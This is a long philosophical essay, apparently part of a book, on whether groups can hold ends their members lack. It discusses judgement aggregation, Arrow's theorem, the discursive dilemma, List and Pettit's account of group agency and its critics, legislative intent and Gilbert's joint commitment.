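Groups can still reach consistent judgements by giving up one of the requirements. They could give up anonymity by letting one person decide, or universal domain if their disagreements have a simple enough structure. Suppose an odd number of members can stand in a line so that, for every proposition, all those who accept it are on one side of those who reject it. Majority voting will then always give the views of the person in the middle, which are consistent by assumption. But a group can't count on its members' disagreements having this structure.

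Another option is to give up completeness and require more than a bare majority. List and Pettit report that with k propositions, counting a proposition and its negation as one, the group's judgements will be consistent if each needs the support of more than (k − 1)/k of the members. The employees have four propositions, so each judgement would need more than three-quarters of the members, which means all three of them. They would agree to reject the sacrifice and would have no collective view on the danger, the safety measure or the loss of pay. They would still reach a decision here, but many groups with such a demanding rule would hardly ever reach one.

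A premise-based procedure gives up systematicity, since the group derives its conclusion from its other judgements and ignores what the members think of the conclusion itself. List and Pettit regard systematicity as the most controversial of their three conditions. If some propositions are reasons for others, there may be a good case for treating them differently. But people can disagree about which ones are the reasons. Someone who is certain that the company cannot afford the sacrifice might start from that and conclude that one of the premises must be false.

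### Which rules prevent which results

A group can ensure that the winner is at least one member's first choice by counting only first choices. For the trustees, this would mean giving up M, even though two of them prefer it whichever alternative it is compared with. Similarly, the club could vote on whole programmes, so that at least one member would have voted for the winning programme. But this would have been impractical for a ballot as long as California's.

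A group can more easily avoid a result that everyone likes less than some other option if members vote on the options directly. The voting rule only has to meet Arrow's unanimity condition. The Borda count does, because if everyone ranks X above Y, X gets more points than Y from each of them. But some direct votes can still produce such a result. Suppose three people rank four options, from best to worst, as X, Y, W, V; V, X, Y, W; and W, V, X, Y. All three prefer X to Y. If they first vote on X against V, V wins. V then loses to W, and W loses to Y. The group ends up with Y because X was eliminated before Y came up for a vote.

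The unanimity condition also cannot protect a preference that all members share if the group never votes on it. The employees all prefer keeping their pay rise, and any rule that met the condition would let them keep it if they voted on the sacrifice itself. Under the premise-based procedure, they vote instead on the danger, the measure and the loss, and they are divided on all three, so the condition does not apply. Similarly, if Ana, Ben and Chloe would all rather have no events than three, the club never finds out, because it only asks them about one event at a time.

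A final vote on the sacrifice would solve this problem but bring back the original one, because the employees would have accepted three premises and rejected the conclusion that follows from them.

Suppose they stick with the premise-based procedure, and the company cancels the pay rise and orders the safety equipment. We can tell from the table that none of them thought they should do this, but we can't tell whether it is an end of the employees, of the manager who placed the order, or of the company itself, because the votes would be the same in each case.

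## Whether a social preference is anybody's preference

Economists call the ranking that an aggregation rule produces a "social preference". The term may be only a label for the output of a function, though it suggests that a group can prefer things. If a group can, one would expect it to have ends as well.

### Three readings of the output

Suppose Dina, Eli and Faye use the Borda count, and the result ranks project M above project A. An economist would say that their charity socially prefers M to A, which could mean any of three things.

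"The charity prefers M to A" could describe a decision, meaning only that under its rules the charity will not fund A when it could fund M. A coin toss can also settle which of two projects gets the money, though a coin has no preferences. Whoever carries out the decision will have an end, but this doesn't tell us whether the charity has one.

A social preference could also be a judgement about welfare. An auditor might use the Borda count to judge that M would be better than A for the trustees taken together. That judgement would be hers, even if she had never met the trustees, and she need not be trying to bring anything about. If she is right, M is good for the group, but the beekeepers' orchard showed that a good need not be an end.

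Finally, it could describe an attitude of the charity itself, in addition to the trustees' own attitudes. This is the only reading on which the output could be the charity's end without a further step, such as the trustees later adopting M as their own aim. Even then, the attitude would have to be more than a preference, because a charity that aimed at M would take steps to achieve it, such as looking for another builder if the first went bankrupt.

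### Buchanan's objection to Arrow

Arrow required a group's ranking to be transitive. In a history of his field that the Public Choice Society (2024) has put online, the economist James Buchanan says Arrow asked whether individual orderings can generate a social ordering that is rational in a similar way. Buchanan had objected to the question itself in a 1954 article, "Social Choice, Democracy, and Free Markets".

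1. Only something with ends or values of its own can be rational or irrational.
2. Individuals have ends and values, but a society does not.
3. So a society cannot be irrational, and nobody can demand that its choices be consistent on the ground that rationality requires it.

To see the appeal of the first premise, imagine a woman who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. She might pay a little for each swap and end up where she started with less money, having defeated her own ends. When the trustees go through the same cycle, a different pair approves each swap and gets something both its members wanted, and no trustee has contradicted themselves.

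The second premise expresses Buchanan's individualism. He was already arguing in 1949 that economists should explain both governments and markets by tracing what they do to the choices of individuals (Essential Scholars 2023). In his 1954 article, he writes that voting and markets rest on a philosophy that "presumes no social utility" (quoted in DBx 2017, *Quotation of the Day*). The New York Review of Books mentions him alongside the philosopher Robert Nozick, who argued in 1974 that it makes no sense to think of a society as choosing.

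Buchanan also thought that people who see a society as a kind of organism with its own values can ask whether its choices are consistent with those values, but have no reason to construct the values from the members' rankings. This seems too quick, because a group's attitudes could depend on what its members think and still differ from what any of them thinks. Pettit holds roughly this view.

Buchanan and Gordon Tullock returned to the subject in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), in the chapter *Individual Rationality in Social Choice*, available on Econlib. They see a group decision as the result of combining individual choices under an agreed rule, and they see no reason to expect the results to be orderly. For example, a resident who votes to hire police officers would presumably vote to hire more if their wages fell, while her neighbour may think the town already has enough. The number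 the town hires depends on the rule that combines their votes, so it is a mistake to treat the town as a single consumer with its own demand for police.

Buchanan and Tullock allow that one can specify goals for a group and then call its actions rational if they serve those goals. They think this may be useful when the members share the goals and agree on how to reconcile them, but that it takes little account of people who want different things from politics.

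Buchanan even thought cycles could be useful, because they stop one majority from getting its way permanently. If the trustees reconsider the choice among A, B and C every year, they might fund A first, then C and then B, with two of the three in favour of each change. Over three years, each trustee's favourite would be funded once. This may be a fair arrangement for three people who disagree, although a single person who switched projects this way might seem indecisive.

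The argument is not independent evidence against group ends, because anyone who believes in them will reject the second premise. But it creates a problem for someone who denies that a legislature is an agent yet calls it irrational because its votes are inconsistent.

### Little's machine and Arrow's reply

The British economist I. M. D. Little had published a related criticism in 1952. He imagined an aggregation rule as a machine. Each person feeds in a card stating whether x is better than y, and the machine produces a card with an answer. Little argued that the machine's card does not express a value judgement, since every value judgement has to be somebody's. If three trustees each feed in a card, the machine's card does not add a fourth value judgement to their three.

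Little accepted that people might use such a machine to make decisions, but he objected that Arrow had treated a decision process as a judgement of welfare, which has to meet different standards. If Eli is judging what would be best for everyone, his judgements should be consistent with one another. But if people's tastes changed, he could make a new ranking, and Little saw no reason why it should relate to the old one in any particular way. Arrow's independence condition, however, requires the new ranking to order any two options as the old one did if nobody has changed their mind about them.

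This limits what Arrow's theorem implies about welfare judgements, but perhaps not by much. In 1976 Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng, and separately Robert Parks, proved similar results for a single set of individual rankings. Their proofs also assume, roughly, that if the same people favour x over y as favour z over w, the judgement must treat the two pairs alike. Someone who thinks it matters how strongly people feel, or how badly off they are, can reject that condition.

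Arrow answered his critics in the 1963 edition of *Social Choice and Individual Values*. He was willing to call his rule a "constitution", a term that suits a process for making decisions, but he still defended consistency because he thought a group's final choice should not depend on the path taken to reach it. Otherwise whoever sets the order of votes can decide the result, as the trustees' chair could. Arrow also worried that a group whose majorities go in circles may be stuck with a policy nobody wants because it cannot agree on a change.

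Arrow's answer to Buchanan is a good one, because it gives a reason for consistency that does not require society to have a mind. A railway timetable should be consistent too, though it has no mind. But Arrow's reason doesn't quite support full transitivity. In 1973 Charles Plott showed that a rule can make a group's choice independent of the path without ranking all the options transitively. This only partly avoids Arrow's theorem, since such rules tend to give some people a veto.

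The answer also doesn't support the view that a social preference is an attitude of the group, because the trustees would have the same reason to stop the chair from manipulating the order of votes whether or not their charity had attitudes.

### Sen on interests and judgements

Amartya Sen partly agreed with Buchanan. In a 1995 lecture, "Rationality and Social Choice", he doubted that the results of a decision procedure should have the consistency of one person's preferences. But he thought that someone judging social welfare does have reason to be coherent, because a person is making the judgement. In 1993 he had also proved a version of Arrow's result without requiring the group's choices to be consistent with one another, so dropping that requirement is not enough to avoid the problem.

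In 1977 Sen distinguished between combining people's interests and combining their judgements. Suppose three people divide a cake by majority vote. Each wants as much as possible, and they start with shares of 40, 40 and 20 per cent. The two with the larger shares can vote to take 10 points from the third person and split them, which leaves 45, 45 and 10. They can then do it again and leave the third person with nothing. Each change has a two-to-one majority, but few people would call it an improvement in the group's welfare. Judging welfare requires knowing how much each person already has, which a list of who wants what does not include.

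If the same three people were instead deciding how to divide a cake among children, their votes would express judgements about a fair division. A two-to-one majority might then be some evidence of what is fair, and one might want to give more weight to the vote of whoever knows which child has had no lunch.

The distinction matters for ends because one can combine people's interests without asking them anything. An official could use income records to calculate the best tax for a town without the residents ever hearing of it. It would be odd to call that tax the town's end. If each resident has judged which tax the town should adopt, they have at least considered what to do together, though a majority of such judgements may still not be an aim.

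### Harsanyi's theorem

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Arrow thought that comparisons between different people's utilities were meaningless, and his theorem reflects this by using only rankings. The economist John Harsanyi used more information. In 1955 he considered preferences among lotteries, such as an even chance of one option or another, and made three assumptions:

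- Each person's preferences meet the standard axioms of expected utility theory. This means that we can give every option a number, the person's utility for it, so that she values a lottery at the average of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.
- The social preferences meet the same axioms.
- If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society.

Harsanyi proved that the social value W of an option x must then be a weighted sum of the individual utilities u₁, …, uₙ, apart from a constant that makes no difference to the ranking:

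W(x) = a₁u₁(x) + … + aₙuₙ(x)

If society must also prefer x to y whenever somebody prefers x and nobody prefers y, we can take all the weights to be positive.

The proof starts from the third assumption, that the social value of a lottery depends only on each person's expected utility. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two lotteries to use. Each person's expected utility is then halfway between what the two lotteries would give them, and by the second assumption the social value is halfway between the lotteries' social values. Other odds, such as 30 and 70 per cent, give averages weighted by those odds. Because social value always averages in the same way as individual utilities, it must be a weighted sum of them plus a constant.

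For example, Gus and Hana are planning a holiday together, and their utilities for the three possible destinations are as follows.

| | Gus | Hana | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountains | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Sea | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Lake | 7 | 7 | 14 |

With equal weights the lake wins, although neither of them ranks it first. The 7 means that Gus would be just as happy with the lake as with a 70 per cent chance of the mountains and a 30 per cent chance of the sea. Both would rather go to the lake than toss a coin between the mountains and the sea, because the toss is worth 5 to each.

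The theorem does not require equal weights, however. If Gus has more than 70 per cent of the total weight, the mountains win. Equal weights have no definite meaning until we decide how to compare Gus's utilities with Hana's. We could multiply all of his by three without changing his preferences, but the mountains would then score 30, the sea 10 and the lake 28.

If all the weights are positive, the sum can never favour an option when everyone prefers another. But this assumes that people agree about the probabilities. The economists Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler give the example of two gentlemen who both want to fight a duel because each is confident of winning. Suppose winning is worth 1 to each, losing is worth −5 and not fighting is worth 0. If both are 90 per cent sure of winning, each expects 0.4 from the duel. A friend who averages their beliefs will give each an even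 chance, so the duel is worth −2 to each and the sum favours calling it off. That may be good advice, but both men reject it, so it is hard to see it as something they prefer.

Harsanyi distinguished what people prefer for themselves from the "ethical" preferences they have when they are impartial, as if they were equally likely to be anyone. If Gus thinks about the holiday impartially, he can have the preference that the sum represents, and so can Hana or an aunt who is staying at home. On this interpretation, the sum is a judgement of welfare that any of them could make. The theorem doesn't show that Gus and Hana, as a pair, also have this preference.

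Buchanan would also reject the assumption that social preferences meet the axioms, at least if it is about society itself. The assumption can be questionable even when it is about an impartial person's preferences. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected that if two options each favour one person, tossing a coin between them seems fairer than simply picking one. With equal weights, Gus and Hana's sum is 10 for the mountains, 10 for the sea and 10 for a coin toss between them, so it doesn't reflect any difference in fairness.

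Some alignment researchers have cited Harsanyi's theorem as a reason to aggregate preferences, although others doubt that AI systems should aim at aggregated preferences. Stuart Russell discusses the theorem in *Human Compatible* (2019) when he considers how a machine should act for many people. The assumption that social preferences are consistent is easier to accept here, because it applies to the machine, which its designers can try to make consistent. If they succeed, the weighted sum will be the machine's objective, but it would take another argument to show that it is also an end of the people the machine serves.

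### Riker on the meaning of votes

Legislatures are a good test of these readings, because lawyers and judges regularly talk about what a legislature intended. In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), William Riker argued that voting results do not have the meaning people give them. He gave two reasons. First, different rules can select different winners from the same preferences, as they do for the trustees, and no rule is clearly the right one. Second, people can vote strategically or control the agenda, so we often can't tell whether a result reflects what the voters wanted.

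In 1956, for example, the US House of Representatives amended a school funding bill to deny federal money to segregated schools, and then rejected the amended bill. Riker inferred that some members who opposed the bill had voted for the amendment in order to make the bill unacceptable to southern Democrats. If he was right, the vote on the amendment is poor evidence that a majority wanted to fund integrated schools. Political scientists disagree about how many members voted this way.

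Riker still thought elections were valuable because they let citizens remove officials. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* notes that some of his readers conclude that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea. DBx similarly believes Arrow proved there is no such will. This goes further than the theorem, which is about rules that must work for every combination of rankings. The theorem doesn't show that a particular group has no common will on a particular question, especially if its members agree.

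Riker's point about rules also casts less doubt on a group's decisions than on its attitudes. A tennis player can win a match even though her opponent wins more points. She would have lost under another scoring system, but she has still won, because both players accepted the rules. Similarly, the charity has decided on M if the trustees adopted the Borda count beforehand. But if they had no good reason to choose that rule over a run-off, it is harder to believe that the count revealed something the charity already wanted.

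### Does a legislature have intentions?

The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle applied this line of thought to the courts in a 1992 article, "Congress Is a 'They,' Not an 'It'". Judges sometimes interpret an unclear statute by asking what Congress intended. Shepsle argued that only the members have intentions, and those who voted for a bill may have had different reasons, so there is no single purpose to find. He added that a majority would usually have preferred some other version of the bill to the one that passed, but that version never came to a vote because of how committees and party leaders control the agenda.

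Richard Ekins, a legal scholar, defends legislative intent in *The Nature of Legislative Intent* (2012). He agrees that one cannot find it by adding up what the members privately want. But he thinks legislators act together on a plan, much like Bratman's two house painters. They share a standing intention to change the law when there is good reason to, and they accept a procedure for doing so. A bill sets out a scheme that every member can examine. When a majority votes for the bill, the legislature adopts the scheme, and its intention is to change the law in that way. Members who voted no can also regard this as an act of the legislature, since they accept the procedure.

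Shepsle's slogan does not by itself show that Ekins is wrong. The detectives in Miller's example are also a "they", but they have a collective end, even though each may have a different reason for wanting to catch the murderer. It also matters little that a majority would have preferred another bill, since Gus and Hana can both aim at a holiday by the lake although each would rather go somewhere else. Shepsle has a stronger case when a court asks about something the bill's supporters never considered, or when few of them knew what was in it. Ekins can reply that members may adopt a scheme without knowing every detail, but this does not help if the scheme itself does not settle the question.

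Ekins's account also leaves some claims about group ends unsupported. Legislatures usually take a final vote on the whole text of a bill, so at least a majority has chosen it as a whole, even if some of that majority dislike it. When the House of Representatives passed both the budget and the trade agreement in 1993, members could examine and adopt each scheme separately, so the House plausibly intended each. But it never voted on the combination, which few members supported, and Ekins gives no particular reason to think that it intended the two as a package.

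### What the theory leaves undecided

A group does not need a complete ranking to have an end. A woman can try to finish a novel without knowing whether she would rather take up chess or pottery afterwards, and a charity can try to build a clinic without ranking its third and fourth choices. So even if Arrow's theorem rules out a satisfactory social ranking, a group may still have ends.

A consistent group ranking does not establish that the group has an end. Suppose a newspaper asks three readers to rank the charity's four projects, and their answers match those of the trustees, Dina, Eli and Faye. The Borda count would then give the same ranking for both groups, with M at the top. Nobody would think that the readers were trying to carry out M. The trustees may well be trying to, because they control the money, have agreed to act on the result and will want to know what went wrong if nothing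 happens. The function that produces the group ranking uses only the individual rankings and none of these other facts.

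## Arguments that a group can hold an end its members lack

The charity's trustees, unlike the newspaper's readers, have an organisation through which they can act. Philip Pettit and Christian List think a group with enough organisation can be an agent in its own right, with attitudes that none of its members has. Margaret Gilbert and Michael Bratman offer two other ways for a group to intend something that its members do not.

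### Pettit and List's argument

Pettit set out the main argument in 2003, and he and List developed it in their book *Group Agency* (2011). It has roughly this structure:

1. A group that pursues a purpose over time has to keep the judgements it acts on consistent.
2. Settling each question by majority vote cannot guarantee consistency when the questions are connected.
3. So such a group has to be ready to adopt some attitudes that most or even all of its members reject.
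4. Anything that represents its situation, has goals, and acts on both in a reliably consistent way is an agent.
5. Some of these groups do all of this.
6. So they are agents, and the attitudes that their members reject are the groups' own.

Pettit gives two reasons for the claim about consistency. If a political party acts on judgements that conflict, its actions cannot all serve the same purpose. It will also lose its hold on its members and the respect of outsiders. The party could restore consistency by dropping an earlier judgement, but if it always did this, nobody could rely on its word. So it has to let its earlier judgements settle some later questions, whatever its members now think. By contrast, an opinion poll may find majorities among the public for lower taxes, more defence spending and more spending on everything else. Pettit thinks we have no reason to criticise the public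 for this, because each person's views may be consistent and nobody expects the public to make its opinions consistent.

Premise 2 is the discursive dilemma, and List and Pettit's impossibility theorem extends it to many rules besides majority voting.

Premise 4 comes from functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a thing works and not on what it is made of. In *Five elements of group agency* (2023), Pettit describes a robot that sets fallen bottles upright. It scans a table for them and adjusts its approach and grip to each bottle's size and position. He counts the robot as a simple agent but excludes a sunflower that turns to follow the sun, because the sunflower copes with hardly any variation in its circumstances.

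In his earlier paper, Pettit considers why someone might accept that a group behaves like an agent but deny that it is one. One possible reason is that minds must be made of something inherently mental. Pettit responds that brain tissue does not seem inherently mental either. Another is that something steered by remote control is not an agent, but a company's judgements come from its own procedures. A third is that listing the company as an agent alongside its employees seems like double counting. Pettit replies that although the company could not exist without members, it is a separate agent because its attitudes can differ from all of theirs. He does not find this mysterious, because two groups whose members had the same judgements and the same willingness to follow a procedure would also have the same attitudes. He calls such groups persons because we can hold them to what they have said,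 but persons of a "bloodless, bounded, and crudely robotic variety".

### An accounting board and the conditions of the theorem

Alexander and Morley (2021), in *Accounting for groups*, doubt that we can learn much about real groups from List and Pettit's impossibility theorem. They argue that such a theorem applies to the world only if its conditions describe what happens or state norms that people ought to meet, and that most of List and Pettit's conditions do neither. Part of their evidence comes from the International Accounting Standards Board, which writes company accounting rules that over a hundred countries have adopted. Their study draws on interviews with 21 people between December 2009 and September 2016, fourteen of whom had worked for the board or its predecessor.

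One condition of the theorem is that the rule must work for any combination of consistent views. But Kenneth Spencer and David Tweedie had picked all fourteen members of the first board, and they mostly chose people who thought alike. The board still split over whether to value assets at current market prices. Opponents called supporters "space cadets", and supporters called opponents "dinosaurs". Alexander and Morley conclude that selection and group loyalty had ruled out many of the combinations the theorem allows.

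List and Pettit already respond to this in their book. They say that even an ideal panel of experts with no conflicts of interest may disagree widely, and that nothing guarantees their views will line up in a way that keeps majority judgments consistent. This seems right if the aim is to be sure of avoiding inconsistency. But a board whose members' views do line up this way can follow its majorities and never has to adopt an attitude that most of them reject. So the theorem does not show how many groups actually have such attitudes.

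Alexander and Morley also found that the board had been inconsistent. It withdrew a revised standard after critics noticed that its definition of "liability" conflicted with the board's own conceptual framework, but it left in force another standard with a very similar definition. The withdrawal suggests that the board was trying to be consistent, and the surviving definition shows that it did not fully succeed. But people have inconsistent beliefs too and are still agents. Alexander and Morley accept that groups should aim for consistency, and they attribute the lapse to the difficulty of thinking through so many pages of regulation.

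Alexander and Morley mainly argue that we can explain what groups do by looking at individuals. For instance, if the employees in Pettit's example give up their pay rise, we can cite their votes on the three premises and their agreement to follow the procedure. List and Pettit say the autonomy they ascribe to groups is epistemological, because we would have little chance of keeping track of a group's attitudes by following each member separately. Alexander and Morley reply that this claim is not very interesting if it only means that doing so would be difficult.

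They may be right, but a group could still have an end that its members lack. The pay sacrifice can be explained by referring only to the employees, yet all of them opposed it. A group's attitude can depend entirely on what its members do even if none of them has that attitude.

### Members who vote strategically

In *Eliminating Group Agency*, Moen (2021) argues against the claim that groups have to adopt attitudes their members reject. List and Pettit assume that members vote as they think, but Moen argues that members often have a reason not to.

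Moen's example is a committee that will give a junior academic tenure only if she is good at both research and teaching. Of its three members, Ida thinks she is good at both, Jon thinks only her research is good, and Kim thinks only her teaching is. If they vote honestly on research and teaching separately, and the majority results determine the decision, she gets tenure, although Jon and Kim are against it. But suppose the members mainly care about the final decision and know how the others will vote. Jon can then vote that her research is poor, so only Ida votes that it is good, and the candidate does not get tenure. A direct vote on tenure would have the same result. List and Pettit had argued that groups have some autonomy because different procedures can lead to different group attitudes even when the members' views are the same. Moen replies that if members vote strategically, the result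 depends on what they want and the procedure makes no difference.

Moen makes the same claim about members who mainly care about the reasons, but it is less convincing for them. Suppose the committee votes on tenure directly and then adjusts its view of the candidate's research or teaching to fit. Moen expects Jon and Kim to vote for tenure so that the committee accepts that the candidate is good at both. But Jon thinks her teaching is poor. If he votes for tenure, the committee adopts one of his two views. If he votes honestly, it might adopt both or neither, depending on which judgement it changes.

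The problem is most serious in the case that seemed to support Pettit most strongly. All three employees reject the pay sacrifice, yet each premise passes by two votes to one. So any of them can prevent the sacrifice by voting against a premise she accepts, and the other two will be glad she did.

Moen also describes a political party whose three members all believe that greenhouse gases cause global warming. Two of them oppose cutting emissions and, to make sure the party does not support a cut, vote against every premise that would justify one. The party therefore officially denies something that all its members believe. Moen argues that if we treated the party as an agent, we would look for misleading evidence to explain its mistake, when in fact two members were trying to block a policy. This is a problem for the idea that groups form beliefs by reasoning. But the example does not show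 that a group can have an end that none of its members holds, because two of the three members want what the party is now trying to do.

In their book, List and Pettit suggest two remedies for strategic voting. The first is to choose a procedure that suits what the group's members care about, such as voting directly on the conclusion if that is all they care about. Moen replies that the members would then still control the result. The second is to encourage people to care about honesty, by creating a culture in which members approve of sincere votes and disapprove of insincere ones. Moen agrees that if this worked, the procedure would matter again and we would have to treat the group as an agent. But he doubts that members would disapprove of an insincere vote that gave most of them what they wanted, and he notes that List and Pettit also find it hard to see how to bring about the change.

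Pettit could also reply that his argument is mainly about judgements that accumulate over time. Moen's committee decides everything in one sitting, so Jon can see which vote will block tenure. When a party votes on taxes in January, its members may not foresee that the result will affect a decision about public spending in September, and if they don't, they can't vote strategically to influence that decision.

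By September, the members will know about the conflict and may want to discuss it. List and Pettit suggest that a group can treat its first vote as a straw vote and then vote again on which judgement to revise. Moen thinks the result will just reflect bargaining among the members. A second vote also makes it harder to say that no member holds the result, since a majority has now chosen how to resolve the conflict.

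### Whether a group's intentions have to make sense

Flanagan (2017), in *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?*, accepts that groups have intentions but denies that these always fit the group's beliefs. He agrees with List and Pettit that if group intentions always followed from members' attitudes by a rule such as majority voting, some would conflict with the group's own reasons. List and Pettit infer that group intentions do not always follow from such a rule, whereas Flanagan thinks they always do, and that some are therefore not rational in this sense.

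Flanagan's argument is about how we find out what a group intends. We can learn what a prime minister intends without knowing anything about her brain, because she can tell us. A group can speak only through people, and none of them has the special access to its mind that the prime minister has to hers. So we need a rule for working out a group's intentions from its members' attitudes. Flanagan notes that lawyers ascribe a decision to a court whenever most of the judges voted for it, even if a majority also rejected each of the reasons for it. He thinks there are limits, since nobody would ascribe an intention to a group whose majorities preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A.

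Pettit's 2023 paper contains a possible answer, although he does not present it as one. He argues that when members authorise a spokesperson, the group has the attitudes she states because she states them and the members have agreed to act accordingly. Her statements do not report attitudes that the group already had. If so, nobody needs special access to the group's mind. But Flanagan could reply that this is just another rule, under which the group intends whatever its spokesperson announces.

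Flanagan's view allows for group intentions that no member shares. If the employees have agreed to decide by voting on premises, we should use that rule to work out what the company intends, and by that rule it intends the pay sacrifice. He would deny only that the company's intentions have to be as coherent as a person's.

*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* tests Pettit and List's view on decisions of the US Supreme Court. Often, most of the judges agree on a legal rationale but disagree about why it is correct. In 1949, for example, five judges upheld a law that let residents of Washington, D.C., sue people from other states in federal court, but they relied on two different arguments, neither of which had a majority. The paper argues that if later courts treat the Supreme Court as a single rational agent, they should give the stated premises as much weight as the rationale, but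 if they look only at what most of the judges supported, they should give the rationale more weight.

The researchers found sixteen decisions of this type in existing lists and court databases, and could use fourteen of them. They had an AI model, GPT-5, classify later citations of each rationale and its premises as positive, negative or neutral, then compared the balance of positive and negative citations. The rationale did better than the premise in the leading opinion in nine cases, worse in three and equally well in two. A difference this large would arise by chance about 4 per cent of the time. The rationale did better than the premise in the concurring opinion in eleven cases and worse in two, a difference that would arise by chance about 1 per cent of the time. But it did better than both premises in only seven of the fourteen cases, and a joint test of the two comparisons was not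 significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

These results give some support to the view that later judges count votes. But the sample is small, the typical differences were slight, and there may be a legal explanation. Since *Marks v. United States* in 1977, the Supreme Court has told lower courts that when a decision has no majority opinion, they should follow the narrowest ground that the judges in the majority relied on. Judges who discount the other premises may be following this instruction rather than expressing a view about whether the court has a mind. Pettit could also say that his argument doesn't cover the court, because it votes on outcomes and does not force its reasons to be consistent. His argument would then apply to fewer institutions than he and List suggest.

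### What people mean when they say that a group wants something

The philosopher Anthony Quinton believed that a group's attitudes are just a summary of what its members think. For example, when we say the industrial working class is determined to resist a law against trade unions, he thought we mean that all or most industrial workers are. If he were right, nobody could consistently ascribe an attitude to a group and deny it of all the members. Pettit objects that Quinton makes group minds too easy to come by, because we could count every set of people who happen to agree about something as another subject, in addition to the people themselves.

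Jenkins, Dodell-Feder and colleagues (2014), in *The Neural Bases of Directed and Spontaneous Mental State Attributions*, asked how people use this language. They gave 116 students and staff at Yale eight short stories each. In one, some members of a community association want punk at an event and hate classical music, while others want classical and dislike punk, so the association chooses classic rock. In another, a large organization builds a space shuttle, but nobody in it works on every part. One set of participants said whether the group had a certain attitude or knew something, such as whether the association preferred classic rock to all other music. A second set answered the same question about any member, and a third about each member. All used a scale from 1 for "no" to 7 for "yes".

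In the four stories of this type, people agreed much more with the statement about the group than with the one about its members. Their average answer about the group was also clearly above the midpoint, so they were agreeing with the statement, not just rejecting it less strongly. The other four stories showed the opposite pattern. In one of them, the members of an organization that campaigns against the death penalty also form a history society. People were willing to say that the members wanted to fight the death penalty, but much less willing to say that the society did.

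In a second experiment, Jenkins and colleagues scanned people's brains while they read about the mental states of individuals and groups or predicted what those individuals and groups would do. Activity in the regions associated with thinking about other minds did not differ between individuals and groups.

The stories are good evidence against Quinton's account of what people mean, but they do not show that what people say is true, since people also say that a chess program wants to take their queen. The stories are also only indirectly about ends, because preferring classic rock and knowing how to build a shuttle are not ends. The music story is closer to the trustees' choice of M, a compromise that is nobody's favourite, than to the pay sacrifice, which everybody has considered and rejected.

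The history society example bears more directly on ends, because fighting the death penalty is something one can aim at. The society's members all have that end, but as members of a different organization. This suggests that people look at what a group is set up to do, not only at what its members want.

### From an accepted conclusion to an end

The discursive dilemma is about which propositions a group accepts. But a person can accept that she ought to exercise without exercising, and a company can accept that it should give up a pay rise for safety equipment and then do nothing. So Pettit needs a further step to show that the company is trying to get the equipment.

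Pettit argues that if the employees have adopted the premise-based procedure, the company will be disposed to act on its judgement, and in that sense it has an intention. As soon as they vote on the premises, the chairperson can announce that the company intends to give up the pay rise. At that moment, none of the employees intends this or intends to play a part in it. They will form such intentions later, because a group can act only through its members, but he regards these as effects of the company's intention and not as what it consists of.

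This is an appealing description of how people in organisations often come to have their aims. A manager may start looking for a supplier only because the company has decided to buy. But the company's disposition to act consists largely of what people like her are prepared to do. Pettit himself thinks it is always up to individuals whether to act for the group or for themselves. If the employees would all refuse to go along with the sacrifice, the chairperson's announcement would be false, however logical it was. If they would go along, they must already be willing to carry out what the procedure selects, and doing so may itself be one of their ends.

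In his later paper, Pettit says more about what it takes to pursue something. Suppose strangers on a beach form a human chain to save a drowning child. They act together, but Pettit does not count them as a group agent, because nothing about the group settles what it would have done if there had been a life raft, or if the child had been on a crumbling cliff. A company has goals that outlast a particular situation and procedures for working out how to pursue them when circumstances change. This fits the idea that people who have an end correct things when its pursuit is going wrong. If the company's supplier goes bankrupt and its procedures lead someone to find another, there is much better reason to say the company is aiming at safety equipment than if it places one order and never checks whether it arrived.

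But the person who finds the new supplier will normally be trying to get the equipment, even if only because it is her job. So it may seem that a group can have an end that nobody holds, but only until someone starts working on it.

The best reply is that work in a large organisation can be so divided that nobody aims at the result as a whole. One person negotiates prices, another changes the payroll and a third arranges dates for the electricians, and each would be just as happy if the money went towards a new car park. Pettit says members must realise that they are contributing to what the group does, but they need not want to. He compares them to a mountaineer who knows that she is risking her health and regrets it. If each of the three people corrects problems in her own area, the company may reliably correct its course towards a result that none of them cares about. But this only works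 if the company's procedures also deal with problems that fall between their jobs. In many companies a project manager handles those problems, and she will hold the end herself.

In his 2003 argument, Pettit also assumes that the group has a shared purpose from the beginning, which he suggests we can explain by what the members intend and know about one another. So the end that none of them holds may be only a means to something they all want. The employees presumably all want to run their company well but reject the pay sacrifice. The conclusion is still substantial, since people can object strongly to a means. But it would take a different argument to show that a group's ultimate purpose can be one that no member has ever had.

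In the later paper, Pettit lets a group's spokesperson decide its purposes as well, an idea he takes from Thomas Hobbes. But if one person decides what everyone is to pursue and directs them towards it, it is hard to deny that she has that end. Alternatively, Pettit suggests, the group could construct its own voice by combining votes with some method for correcting inconsistencies. If that procedure also chose the group's goals, nobody would need to have selected them as a whole.

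### Gilbert's joint commitment

Gilbert thinks two people can still intend to do something together after both have privately given up on it. Suppose they agree to hike to the top of a hill, but on the way up each decides, without saying so, to go only halfway. Roelofs, in *Joint Mental States and Quasi-Agential Groups*, reports that Gilbert uses a case like this and finds it intuitive that the two still jointly intend to reach the top until they make their change of mind public.

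Her explanation is that they have made a joint commitment, which neither can cancel alone. If one of them turned back without a word, the other could complain that this was not what they had agreed. A private change of mind affects only one person's intentions, so it leaves the joint commitment in place.

Roelofs finds this appealing but thinks that what remains is mainly the hikers' binding commitment to each other. This seems right, because one person can also be bound by a commitment without intending to fulfill it. Someone who promises to return a book and then decides to keep it is still bound by her promise, but she no longer intends to return the book.

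A defender of Gilbert could reply that the commitment may still guide what the hikers do. Each may keep walking because she thinks the other is keen to go on. If a fallen tree blocks the path, they will look for a way round it, and they may even reach the top although neither wanted to. But then each is aiming at the top as a way of keeping her word. If instead both are just waiting for a good moment to stop, nothing they do is aimed at the top. Either way, it is hard to find an end that the pair holds but neither hiker does. The example does show that people can pursue an end together without any of them wanting it for its own sake.

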